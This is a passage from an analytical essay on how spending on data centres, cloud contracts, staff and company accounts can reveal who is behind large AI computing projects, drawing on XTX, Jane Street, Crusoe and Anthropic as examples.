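### How spending could expose the owner

XTX had no reason to hide its Finnish project, but others published much of the information about it. In December 2024, a month before XTX presented its plans for the whole site, the construction company YIT announced that it would build the first data centre. YIT also announced the third building (BeBeez, 2026). A public directory lists the street address and a €100 million building contract (Baxtel's *XTX*).

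A shell company can conceal who owns a data centre, but not the building itself. Construction in Kajaani brought in hundreds of local workers and a trained dog that searched the cable routes for flying squirrels. The firm estimated that the finished building could give off more heat in a year than the whole town uses. The grid operator will also want to know who is going to pay for the electricity.

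The server purchase became public because XTX went to court over the price. Jane Street likewise revealed information when it sued its former traders. A buyer in XTX's position that wanted secrecy would probably have paid the extra $70 million.

Renting computing avoids the building site, but the supplier then knows about the contract and may need to disclose it to lenders or shareholders. Jane Street's five-year contract with the cloud company Crusoe, worth about $13 billion, reached the press through unnamed sources (NDTV Profit, *Crusoe Signs Roughly $13 Billion AI Cloud Deal With Jane Street*). A week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Crusoe was seeking a loan backed by its contracts with Jane Street. Anthropic's contract for $1.25 billion of computing a month reportedly came to light in a filing by SpaceX, which owns the supplier (Smalera 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*).

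Staffing can also be a clue. People in the field notice when well-known researchers join a company nobody has heard of, and accounts can show profits that are very unusual for a company with so few employees. XTX's main technology company made £1.69 billion in 2025 with 127 employees, or about £13 million per employee. The two British companies that do the trading made only £22 million between them, because most of the profit goes to the company that owns the technology. Someone who checked only the names on the trades would have missed almost all of the money. Private American companies, unlike British ones, generally don't have to publish their accounts.

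A large laboratory could hide the spending in its existing computing bill. Another $6.6 billion a year would raise Anthropic's computing spending only about 17% above its third-quarter rate. But its auditors would want to know where the money came from, and so would its shareholders once its shares were listed.

A secret laboratory could buy its chips as a trading firm, as High-Flyer did. Jane Street has signed contracts for about $19 billion of computing, including one with the cloud company CoreWeave, so a trading firm that bought several billion dollars' worth a year wouldn't look odd. A laboratory that wanted to spend as much as Anthropic would need a different explanation for its purchases.
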